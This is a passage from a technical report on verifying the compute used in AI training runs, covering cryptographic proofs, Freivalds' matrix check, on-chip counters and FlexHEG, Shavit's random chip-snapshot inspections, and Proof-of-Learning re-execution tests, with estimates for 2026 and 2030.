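| Sable, 2026 | inference, 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 93 seconds | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve, 2026 | inference, 1,024 tokens | 400 billion, 17 billion active | about 9 seconds | 19 MB |

The zkLLMPoT time is the sum of separate measurements of the model's main operations. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they suit only models whose weights are already public.

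### From inference proofs to a whole training run

The speeds of Sable and FlashProve give a rough estimate of how much longer it would take to prove training than to run it. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, Sable proves about 2.8×10^12 FLOP/s on one GPU and FlashProve about 3.7×10^12. An H100 at 35% utilization trains at about 3.5×10^14 FLOP/s, so proving is roughly 100 times slower than computing. The systems' developers report slowdowns of the same order relative to ordinary inference, 41 to 50 times for Sable and 72 to 94 times for FlashProve.

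If proving training takes as much compute per operation as proving inference, and the work can be split across many GPUs, proving a 10^25 FLOP run would take about 800 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $1.6 billion, compared with $16 million for the training itself. Colossus 2 could do it in about three weeks. Proving the 2030 run would take about 3.6 billion H100-equivalents running for six months, which is four to eleven times as many as chip makers will have sold by the start of 2030 under the projections described earlier.

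The factor of 100 may be too high for large models. The work of proving a matrix product depends mainly on the size of the matrices, which grows more slowly than the number of operations. Liang and colleagues found that a model with 104 times as many parameters took only 8.3 times as long to prove, though this excludes the time to commit to the weights. With 41 trillion parameters in 420 layers, the 2030 model would have layers about 90,000 numbers wide, 18 times as wide as those in the model Solberg tested. If the overhead falls in proportion, proving would take about 6 times as long as training, and the prover would need about 200 million H100-equivalents for six months. That is still more than ten times the size of the cluster that would train the model in 8-bit arithmetic.

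It may also be too low for training, since gradients are often tiny and need more precision than the 8-bit inputs Solberg uses for matrix products. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proofs would multiply the compute needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a 10^25 FLOP run would take 25 times as much compute as the 2030 run. This figure looks dated given the newer proof systems for inference, but nobody has shown a comparable improvement for complete training steps.

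Rounding is a more basic obstacle. GPUs round after nearly every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result, whereas the arithmetic in these proofs is exact. Solberg therefore replaces the model with an integer version, which picks the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. That can be good enough for inference, but in training, small differences build up over a million steps, and an integer version of the run would produce different weights from those the developer releases. The developer would have to train with the proof's exact arithmetic from the start.

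Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving a random sample of the GPU's actual floating-point operations, which takes less effort than proving them all. The chips would hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. An auditor would later pick some steps, and the developer would rerun them and prove that the results match the hashes. For a run like Llama 3.1 405B, the design would add an estimated 2–10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs, mostly because the chips have to do their arithmetic in a fixed order. A prototype is about three years away, thirteen problems remain open, and the design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres.

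### Checking a multiplication with a random vector

A verifier who can see the matrices can check a product using Freivalds' algorithm, from the 1970s, without a cryptographic proof. To check whether AB = C, the verifier picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For n × n matrices, calculating AB takes n³ multiplications, while the check takes only 3n² because it multiplies a matrix by a vector three times.

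Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover claims 51 instead of 50, and the verifier draws r = (2, 3):

- Br = (28, 38), so A(Br) = (104, 236)
- Cr = (104, 239)

The second entries differ, so the claim is false. The verifier would have missed the error only if the second entry of r had been zero.

A check with one random vector of zeros and ones misses a wrong matrix product at most half the time, and a check with k independent vectors misses it with a probability of at most 2^−k (*Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, 2026). If the entries are instead random integers modulo a prime p, a single vector misses a wrong product with a probability of at most 1/p (*Maverick*, 2026), or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime.

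The prover must not know r in advance. If it knew that r would be (2, 3), it could claim (46, 48) as the second row of C, which also gives 236. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore has the checking device fix A, B and the claimed C before it draws r.

For n = 16,384, the width of Llama 3.1 405B, the check takes about 0.02% as many operations as the product, but a larger share of the time. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) found that checking a product with ten vectors, one after another, took 3–12% of the multiplication time at this size. Handling all ten together was six to seven times faster on an H100. Memory is the bottleneck, because the chip has to read all three matrices again, as *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) points out. A checksum calculated during the multiplication avoids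 the rereading and adds almost no overhead, but then the verifier has to trust the prover's chip.

As models get wider, checking their matrix products takes a smaller share of a training run's operations. If the 2030 model is 90,000 wide, checking every product with one vector takes about 0.003% of the run's operations. That is still 7×10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the European threshold for a whole training run.

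Growth does not reduce the data the verifier needs, which consists of the inputs and outputs of every matrix product. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's published layer sizes imply about 80 MB per token, counting values shared between products once. Over 15.6 trillion tokens, that is about 1.2 zettabytes. This is 1/30,000 the size of a log of every operation, but it would still fill 60 million hard drives. The 2030 run would produce about a thousand times as much. To avoid storing it all, a verifier could check the products while the numbers are still in the chip's memory, which requires a trusted device with access to that memory, or have the prover repeat a few sampled steps and check only those.

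The check saves no work when a model multiplies a matrix by a single vector, because repeating the multiplication takes no more work than checking it. This happens when a model generates a single answer token by token, as it does in reinforcement learning. Developers usually generate many answers at once, which combines the vectors into a matrix, so the check saves work again.

Rounding also makes A(Br) and Cr differ slightly, even for an honest product. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) measures how large the difference gets in honest runs and accepts anything below that. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, the tolerance was about 0.0006, and a corrupted product gave a difference of 0.002. The 16-bit format BF16, common in training, rounds much more coarsely than the 32-bit numbers in *Kernel Contracts*, so it needs a wider tolerance, which lets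 larger changes through. Someone could perhaps use that tolerance to tamper with a model. This matters less for compute accounting, because a prover hiding a second training run has to hide entire matrix products, which don't fit into changes in the last digits.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) suggests using Freivalds' check for governance, but applies it to puzzles in which a challenger has a GPU multiply matrices until a hash of the result meets some condition. The challenger then uses the check to verify the winning product with little computation. This shows that the chip did a certain amount of work for the challenger, but not what it was doing the rest of the time.

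### Counting inside the chip

Counters record how much arithmetic a chip did, but not whether the results were right or what the arithmetic was for. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses and power, according to Ansari. They are meant for debugging, and firmware can access them, so they would be useful mainly to a regulator dealing with a cooperative company.

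Ansari describes two designs that would be harder to cheat. One spreads thousands of small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and stops the part of the chip it controls when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, places a second processor, the "guarantee processor", in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip to monitor the chip's instructions and data. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys or destroys fuses in the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British government research agency ARIA, presents the design. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne,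 2025) covers versions for new chips and for retrofitting, including one that repurposes the chip's network interface.

Besides counting operations, FlexHEG could save snapshots of a chip's memory for inspectors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists limiting dataset size and checking a model's architecture among the device's other possible uses. Nobody yet knows how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through a second processor.

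The records would be small. A signed reading with the chip's identity, the time and the count might take 100 bytes. Hourly readings from Llama 3.1 405B's 16,384 chips would total about 3 GB for the whole run. The 2030 run, on 16 million H100-equivalents for six months, would produce about 7 TB, which fits on one hard drive. The size depends on the number of chips and how many hours they run, so faster chips can do more arithmetic without adding to the records.

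A data centre's total operation count can sometimes rule out a large training run. If all its counters add up to 8×10^24 FLOP since it opened, nobody has trained a 10^25 FLOP model entirely on that site. But the largest sites now perform 10^25 FLOP in less than a day. When a site's normal monthly total is dozens of times the threshold, the total is almost no help in determining whether a single job crossed it.

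*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could account for its individual jobs. The data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, and the verifier would confirm enough entries to show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a prohibited run. Counters would give the verifier a more reliable total to start from, but the verifier would still need another way to check the entries.

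The verifier also has to trust a lot of hardware. Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can sign any count. The counter has to cover every number format, or a developer could train in one it misses. The verifier must also trust that the manufacturer hasn't built in a way around the counter, which is hard for a state whose rival designs the chips. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for the guarantee processor so that all sides can inspect them, but Baker and colleagues list confirming that a finished chip matches its published design as an open problem.

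None of this hardware is ready. Ansari's 2026 review cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. It also cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. If chip makers started at the end of 2026, wide deployment would be complete in mid-2032 at the earliest, probably after the 2030 run. Retrofitting could be faster. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version of FlexHEG could be designed and tested in less than two years. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security.

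Without a retrofit, the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025 would remain uncounted. By 2030 they may make up only 2–6% of all H100-equivalents ever sold, but if they still worked, they would be enough for the 2030 run.

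## Shavit's plan to inspect a random sample of chips

In 2023, Shavit proposed that each chip save the piece of the model it is holding about once every ten days. This would record far less than a counter or a proof would need. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read what they had saved and ask the developer which training run it came from. A developer could hide a large run only if the sample missed every chip used in it, or if the developer had an innocent explanation for the weights from the forbidden run.

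### From the chip's memory to the inspector

Large models don't fit into the memory of one chip, so developers split the weights into shards, one per chip. In Shavit's design, the firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) briefly pauses the chip at random moments, saves a copy of its shard (a weight snapshot) to storage that the developer controls, and calculates a hash of it. The firmware either keeps the hash in memory that no other software can change, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, in which case the chip resumes work only after the server confirms receipt. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

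The records are small. The 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B would have saved about 128,000 snapshots in 78 days. The hashes of those snapshots would take up about 4 MB, and the copies of the weights would take up at most 10 petabytes, which assumes each copy filled all 80 GB of an H100's memory.

The developer also keeps a training transcript of each run, with its settings, the order of its data and regular checkpoints. For every snapshot, the developer gives the verifier a hash of the transcript for the training that produced it. Small runs need transcripts too, since nobody can tell from a shard alone how large a run it came from.

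Either the inspector travels to the data centre, or the developer removes any storage with sensitive data and ships the server to a neutral site. The inspector compares the chip's serial number with the one on the list, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit does not rely on remote reports alone, because an owner with unlimited physical access can probably defeat a chip's security features. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be hard to hide from an inspector.

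### Why one snapshot can identify a whole run

A shard contains millions or billions of numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards. Training with the same starting weights, data and settings produces nearly the same shard every time, while a different run has practically no chance of producing it. The verifier can therefore use a shard from a single chip to demand the history of the entire run. The verifier needs that history because the shard doesn't show what the other shards contain or even how many there are. The verifier can get the size of the model and the amount of data from a transcript that matches the shard, which is enough to calculate 6ND up to the snapshot.

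A snapshot from before the run crossed the threshold doesn't prove that the run crossed it, because the developer could claim to have stopped training right after the snapshot. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs that reach at least twice the threshold. To catch runs at the legal threshold, the verifier can set the target at half that figure, which doubles the number of inspections.

The developer could also invent a false history that ends in the same shard. The verifier would have to test the transcript by repeating parts of the training. The plan depends on how well such tests work.

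### The number of inspections

Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m / T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Shavit's examples |
|---|---|---|
| s | chips to inspect in each monitoring period | the result |
| p | desired probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | training compute of the run, in FLOP | varies |
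| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64×10^19, roughly an H100's 16-bit peak |
| C | number of chips in the stock | varies |
| T | length of the run in days | not stated, but 365 fits |
| T_m | length of a monitoring period in days | 30 |
| f | average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

The equation applies the sampling formula 1 − (1 − q)^k to chips. A run of 9.9×10^24 FLOP needs about 115,000 chip-days on H100s, or 314 chips for a year. If those chips are among 100,000 H100s, a randomly chosen chip has a 0.31% chance of being one of them. The chip must also have saved a snapshot. If it saves one every ten days on average, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%. An inspection therefore has about a 0.30% chance of finding evidence. The probability that all k inspections miss is (1 − 0.0030)^k, which falls to 10% at k = 771. The factor T_m/T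 in the equation converts this yearly total to about 63 inspections in each 30-day period.

The table gives Shavit's results for two past runs and three projected ones. The projected runs follow the Chinchilla rule, with models of 280 billion, 1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters.

| Run | FLOP | H100s needed for a one-year run | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
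|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14×10^23 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.56×10^24 | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 280 billion parameters | 9.9×10^24 | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 1.27×10^26 | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| 10 trillion parameters | 1.3×10^28 | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

These numbers are for runs that last a year. If the run takes only 30 days, the number of inspections falls from 771 to 758 and from 58 to 43, because the developer has to use more chips at once.

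Changing the length of a run does little to help the developer avoid detection. A run of 10^25 FLOP produces about 11,600 snapshots however the developer schedules it, because it takes the same number of chip-days. Using more chips for less time spreads the snapshots over more chips, and Shavit proves that this can only raise the chance of detection. With fewer chips and a longer run, each inspection is less likely to find a chip used in the run, but more inspections take place before the run ends. Even a run 100 times as long lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%.

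Splitting a run among several companies is a better way to evade detection. Suppose ten companies of equal size each do a tenth of the work, and the verifier inspects only one of them, checking enough chips to have a 90% chance of detecting the run if all of it were there. With only a tenth of the run there, the chance falls to 21%. To counter this, Shavit proposes treating all the chips in the world as one stock, which requires many more inspections.

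Inspectors also can't save much work by checking all eight chips in a typical server. Those chips have usually worked on the same run, so checking the other seven mainly helps in the rare case that the first has no snapshot.

### The same equation with the chips of 2026 and 2030

When a run takes up only a small part of the stock, the length of the run cancels out. With Shavit's settings, the equation becomes

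inspections per year ≈ 2.4 × (365 × a × C) / H

The expression in brackets is the amount of computation that the whole stock could perform in a year. The number of inspections depends on the run's share of that capacity, not on the size of the stock, and a run that uses a thousandth of it requires about 2,400 inspections a year. Raising the probability of detection from 90% to 99% doubles the number. Faster chips don't change it if total capacity stays the same, but inspectors should pick fast chips more often than slow ones, because a developer could otherwise put its hidden run on a few of the fastest.

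Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If sales keep growing at the current rate, the total will reach about 860 million by the start of 2030, so one billion is a plausible but high figure for that year.

| Run | Inspections a year, 20 million H100-equivalents | Inspections a year, 1 billion H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold | 153,000 | 7.6 million |
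| 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold | 15,300 | 764,000 |
| 5×10^26 FLOP, Grok 4 | 3,100 | 153,000 |
| 2×10^29 FLOP, the 2030 run | – | 380 |

Catching the 2030 run would take about an eighth as many inspections as catching Grok 4's run takes in the smaller stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. Catching a run of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, would take 50 times as many inspections in 2030 as it takes in the smaller stock. A run the size of Grok 4's would be as hard to find in 2030 as a run at the European threshold is in the smaller stock.

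This is because the largest training runs grow 5× a year while chip sales grow 2.5×, according to Epoch AI. If the stock of chips grows as fast as sales, the number of inspections needed to catch the largest run halves every year, while the number for a fixed threshold rises by 2.5×. The stock may be growing somewhat faster, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that it tripled in 2025. The halving lasts only while the largest runs take up a growing share of the world's chips. After that, the number of inspections needed to catch them stays constant.

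The number of inspections needed grows faster if the rule targets a particular ability. Better training methods cut H by a factor of about three each year while the stock of chips grows by 2.5×, so inspections would have to increase about 7.5-fold each year to keep up with both.

A regulator with a fixed threshold and a small budget would still catch the biggest violators. Nearly all the snapshots from a run of 5×10^26 FLOP come after it has passed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so about 3,100 inspections a year are enough to catch it. That many inspections would have only a 4.5% chance of catching a run that exceeded the threshold by 10^25 FLOP. In 2030, the 380 inspections that are enough to catch the largest run would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of catching one that exceeded the threshold by 10^25 FLOP.

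The size of the stock is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that data to January 2026. Using 15 million instead of 20 million would lower the first column by a quarter. But *The New York Times*, quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*, reported in July 2026 that the number of AI chips in data centres was expected to double roughly every nine months. If the stock has doubled since the end of 2025, the figures for late 2026 are twice those for 20 million.

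The value of *a* also matters. Shavit assumes that training uses each chip's full peak speed, which favours the developer. At 35% utilization, a run would need almost three times as many chip-days, and the verifier would need only about a third as many inspections. But his figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, while H100-equivalents compare chips by their 8-bit speed, as Voronoi's *Ranked* explains. A developer training in 8-bit needs half as many chip-days for the same FLOP, which doubles the number of inspections needed. The two corrections nearly cancel. At the 43% utilization that NVIDIA measured in 8-bit, every figure in the table falls by about 15%.

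### How many inspectors

Shavit compares the staff required with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. He assumes there are 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP on these chips would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the plan would need about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

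He meant this to describe the world after several more years of growth. His chips add up to 30 million H100-equivalents, a level the world probably passed during 2026. With a billion H100-equivalents, the same threshold would require about 7,600 inspectors, 27 times as many as the IAEA has. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would require about 760. For the 2030 run, one inspector could do all the work in less than half a year.

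A thousand chips a year is about four per working day. That seems feasible if the servers arrive at a central site, but perhaps optimistic if each inspector has to find traces of tampering by a foreign intelligence service. The estimate also leaves out the people and chips needed to check transcripts.

Checking a single company would take far fewer inspections. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A government that looked only at those chips would need about 13,000 inspections a year to catch a run of 10^25 FLOP, and 260 to catch one of 5×10^26. A national regulator could realistically do this, as long as it has no reason to suspect that the company is sharing a run with others.

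### Snapshots interrupt the run

Snapshots could slow large training runs. The chips in a run work in step, so when one freezes to save a snapshot, the others may have to wait. If each snapshot took a tenth of a second, Llama 3.1 405B's chips would together have saved one every 53 seconds, and waiting would have taken up at most 0.2% of the training time. The 2030 run might use two million chips, each eight times as fast as an H100. Together they would save more than two snapshots a second, and the run could lose up to a fifth of its time. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead far more readily than a 20% one.

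The verifier could reduce the frequency to one snapshot per chip every 100 days. The loss would fall to about 2%, but only 26% of chips would have a snapshot after 30 days. The number of inspections for the 2030 run would rise from 380 to 1,400, which is still easy. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, however, it would rise from 7.6 million to 28 million. The frequency can't be set separately for each kind of run, because the firmware has no information about which run its chip is part of. A frequency that suits frontier runs therefore makes a low threshold even harder to enforce.

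Shavit also considers having a trusted server request snapshots less often. The developer would then have to relay each request, and could replace the weights before the chip received it.

### Keeping the list of chips complete

Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so Shavit wants an international group of governments to keep a directory of every AI chip and its owner. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or less, the kind used for AI. Monitors would count the chips at these factories and follow them through cutting, packaging and sale. If any went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Governments could look for new factories by tracking sales of the lithography machines that print the chips.

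Chip ownership is concentrated enough to make a directory practical. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Others owned the remaining 29%, or nearly six million of the 20 million H100-equivalents. At 35% utilization, about 900 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in a year. In the same time, a run of 5×10^26 FLOP would need 46,000 H100s, and the 2030 run would need 18 million. The directory therefore has to be almost complete to enforce a low threshold, but it can have fairly large gaps if the threshold covers only frontier runs.

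The inspections also test the directory, because an owner who has secretly sold a chip can't produce it when the inspector asks for it. With 3,100 inspections a year, the verifier has a 95% chance of noticing if one chip in a thousand is gone, or 20,000 out of 20 million. With 380 inspections among a billion chips, 0.8% would have to be missing, or about eight million chips, for the verifier to have the same chance. A verifier would therefore want more inspections in 2030 than the largest run alone requires.

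Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres. They expect developers to become better at training one model across many sites, so several small data centres could do the work of a large one. Shavit's method would work just as well then, because the inspectors sample chips wherever they are. But Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and checks at data centre exits if occasional inspections might miss chips being moved.

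### Chips outside the system

Old chips set a lower limit on the size of run that the system can detect. In 2023, Shavit worried about hundreds of thousands of chips that lacked the necessary security features and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find. None of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is known to log weights in this way. If new chips started doing so, the logged share would rise quickly, because the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the total stock, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. But the old chips would be as fast as before, and as long as the 20 million H100-equivalents kept working, they could perform more than 20,000 runs of 10^25 FLOP a year.

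Exemptions cause the same problem. Scientists use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows no simple way for firmware to tell this apart from training. He would also like to spare schools and small research projects the cost of compliance. His guarantee therefore covers only the chips that owners have agreed to have monitored. If 1% of 20 million H100-equivalents were exempt, those chips could perform four runs the size of Grok 4's each year. In a stock of a billion, 1% could perform half of the 2030 run in a year.

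Consumer graphics cards are also outside the system, partly because Shavit considers monitoring people's own computers unacceptable. For now, these cards are poorly suited to large runs. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card can exchange 64 GB of data a second with other chips, compared with 900 GB for an H100. Researchers have trained models over slow connections, but doing so is considerably slower and more expensive.

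### Trusting the firmware and the transcript

All the probabilities assume that the firmware logs what it should. Chip makers would have to sign approved versions and prevent owners from reinstalling older versions that lack logging. Owners could also postpone the update until just before an inspection, so the chips would have to report earlier that they had installed it. Shavit cites Nvidia's use of firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards as a precedent. It isn't entirely reassuring, since one of Nvidia's own drivers lifted the limit and the company had to reinstate it in 2021.

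Like on-chip counters, the logs are only as trustworthy as the chip's secret key and its manufacturer. Inspecting more chips doesn't solve this, because they could all have convincing false logs. Shavit also recommends open designs for the security hardware, but he considers protection against supply-chain attacks outside the scope of his plan.

The firmware must also find the weights in the chip's memory, and each training program stores them in a different place. The developer could say where they are, and the chip could save a copy of the program so inspectors can check the developer's claim later. A stricter version would let chips run only code that a trusted server had approved. This would be more reliable but more intrusive, since the server would have to examine every training program before it ran.

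Reinforcement learning weakens one of the better protections against false transcripts. In ordinary training, the developer can commit to the data and settings before the run starts, when it can't yet know which weights a later snapshot will contain. This makes it much harder to invent a training history that matches the snapshot afterwards. In reinforcement learning, much of the data doesn't exist until the run is under way, and Shavit sees no obvious way to extend the method to this case. This limitation matters more now than it did in 2023 because developers spend a larger part of their compute on reinforcement learning.

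### How close the parts are to working

Scher and Thiergart rated the parts of such a system in November 2024:

| Part | Feasibility | Time to design and introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Directory of chip owners and locations | High | less than 1 year |
| Register of training transcripts | High | less than 1 year |
| Starting weights that a verifier can recreate | High | less than 1 year |
| Chips that show signs of tampering | High | 1–5 years |
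| Logging of weights on the chip | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Proof that a transcript is genuine | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |

Scher and Thiergart use "high" to mean that they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" to mean that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. They assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their estimates.

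A government overseeing its own companies could begin with the directory and the transcripts, which need no new hardware. Scher and Thiergart think logging weights is probably worth trying on existing chips too, though better security would make the logs more reliable. Rival states would need much more confidence in the chips, which could take years. If serious work on logging started at the end of 2026, it would finish between late 2027 and late 2031. Developers would then have to replace or upgrade most of their chips before the logs covered a run the size of the one projected for 2030.

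## Re-running sampled parts of a training run

An inspector who finds a weight snapshot on a chip still has to check whether the developer's account of its training is true. Repeating the whole run would answer this but would take as much compute as the original. Repeating a few stretches takes far less. The best-known method is Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021.

One scheme for proving who trained a model was designed to settle ownership disputes. A thief who copies a finished model has only its final weights, while the real developer also has the data order, settings and checkpoints that led to them. The scheme is meant to make that history hard to fake. Verifying a compute threshold is harder, because the developer did train the model and may want to misreport how.

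### How Proof-of-Learning works

The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals during training and records which data it used in between. As Shavit describes it, the verifier then does the following:

1. Check that the first checkpoint looks like random starting weights.
2. Choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, W_i and W_(i+s), that are s training steps apart.
3. Start from W_i, train for s steps on the recorded data, and call the result W′_(i+s).
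4. Accept the interval if ‖W_(i+s) − W′_(i+s)‖ < ε.

The double bars mean the distance between the two sets of weights, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The tolerance ε allows for small differences that arise even when everyone is honest.

Jia and colleagues used a rule of thumb to choose which intervals to check. If the verifier draws them at random instead, the usual formula gives the probability of detection. For a run with 10,000 intervals, of which 1% are false, checking 300 at random repeats 3% of the training and has a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval.

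### Why an honest repetition gives a different result

Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

A matrix product contains sums of thousands of numbers, and different types of GPU split these sums differently, which changes the rounding error. In some operations, the order of addition can vary between runs even on the same GPU. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so the differences accumulate, and longer intervals need a larger ε.

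The differences can be large. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) repeated 50-step segments of training for small image classifiers and set the tolerance at ten times the largest honest error. Depending on the run, that tolerance was between 5% and 84% of the distance the weights moved during the segment.

The simplest way for developers and verifiers to reduce the differences is to use the same type of chip. According to Baker and colleagues, the remaining random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating in some training experiments.

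Controlled rounding goes further by having the developer record which way its chips rounded, so that the verifier can copy those decisions. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) calculated in *OVIG* that this adds 4.75 times as much computation as their own method, which accepts small differences. It also needs about 1,150 times as much storage, because the developer has to record rounding decisions throughout the model even when training only a small part of it.

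Reproducible operators are versions of the basic calculations that add numbers in the same order on every chip. They make exact comparison possible, but they run somewhat slower than versions that use the best order for each chip. The 2–10% that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate for their proof design is a rough guide to the size of this slowdown.

Refereed comparison uses reproducible operators to resolve a disagreement between two parties that have done the same job. A referee finds the first step at which their results differ and recalculates only that step. By halving the range each time, the referee would need about 24 comparisons to find one step among the 14 million in the 2030 run. But a second party has to do the whole job first, so the method takes at least as much compute as another run. It suits small jobs that two competing providers can both do.

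### False records and stricter tests

Later researchers showed that Proof-of-Learning could accept false records, and that making such records could take less compute than honest training. Shavit therefore proposed a stricter requirement, proof of the training transcript, which must hold even if the cheater knows the true transcript and uses more compute to make a false one than it used for training. This matters because a state that badly wants a forbidden model might well use twice the compute to hide it.

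Shavit defines such a proof as a pair of procedures, one for training and reporting and the other for verification. The verifier must accept a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small. A false transcript is one whose data or settings differ substantially from the true ones. The method is "J-efficient" if verification takes at most J time. It is "F-hard" if no procedure taking less than F time can turn a true transcript into a false one that the verifier accepts with probability above 1 − δ₂. A good method has a small J and an F well above the time the original run took. Shavit left finding such a method as an open problem, and two years later Baker and colleagues still described the available tests as heuristic.

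A developer could cheat by reporting a run of 3×10^25 FLOP as four runs of 7.5×10^24, each below the European threshold and each starting from the weights where the last one ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed. The verifier could then recreate the starting weights, and the second of the four reported runs would fail immediately because its starting weights came from the first.

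Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods. The developer has to commit to a transcript before it knows which tests the transcript must pass.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud added tests of the training data in 2023. Models tend to do unusually well on examples they have just seen, so one test checks whether a checkpoint does so on the data the developer claims to have used shortly before it. Another checks for sudden jumps in the weights between checkpoints. The researchers also require the data order to be verifiably random, so that a cheater cannot arrange the data to steer the weights towards a chosen result.

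According to Baker and colleagues, researchers have done only limited experiments with these tests. A random data order also doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data as it trains. There, the verifier would need to check how the model produced the data, and nobody has shown how to do this reliably.

The developer can also cheat in the program itself. The program might load ready-made weights instead of calculating them, and a verifier who ran it would get the same result. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring a standard structure, with separate functions for the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. The verifier could then replace the backward pass with its own version and look more closely at the forward pass, where a cheater has the most freedom.

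### Two schemes from 2026

OVIG is meant for customers who pay someone else to fine-tune a model. It compares gradients instead of weights, and the verifier can use different chips from the provider's. Before the job starts, someone trains honestly for a few intervals on several types of GPU and measures how much the gradients differ. The acceptance boundary is set at three times the largest differences.

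After training, the provider commits to all its checkpoints, and a committee re-runs randomly selected intervals. For each interval, the committee uses the same batch to calculate gradients at its own final weights and at the provider's. It then compares the whole distribution of differences with the boundary, because a single overall distance could hide a large change in a few weights.

Su and colleagues tested four types of model, including the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B, and calibrated the boundary on ten types of GPU. In most tests they trained only one part of the model, which for Qwen3-4B had about 25 million parameters. In one test the trained part had about a billion parameters.

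OVIG caught every tested form of cheating in the intervals the verifier checked. In one test, the provider skipped one of every ten small batches to save work. In others, it reused old gradients, secretly used a less precise number format, or altered the data. Each test had 1,000 intervals, of which 200 were false. The verifier rejected all 200 false intervals and none of the honest ones.

In a harder test, a provider tried to change selected predictions by making the largest alteration the verifier would accept. With no check, it succeeded for 86 of 100 predictions in Qwen3-4B. It never succeeded against OVIG, even with 2,000-step intervals. Against the distance test from Proof-of-Learning, it never succeeded with one-step intervals, but it succeeded for 31% of predictions at 400 steps and all of them at 2,000. A version of the memorization test did no better than having no check.

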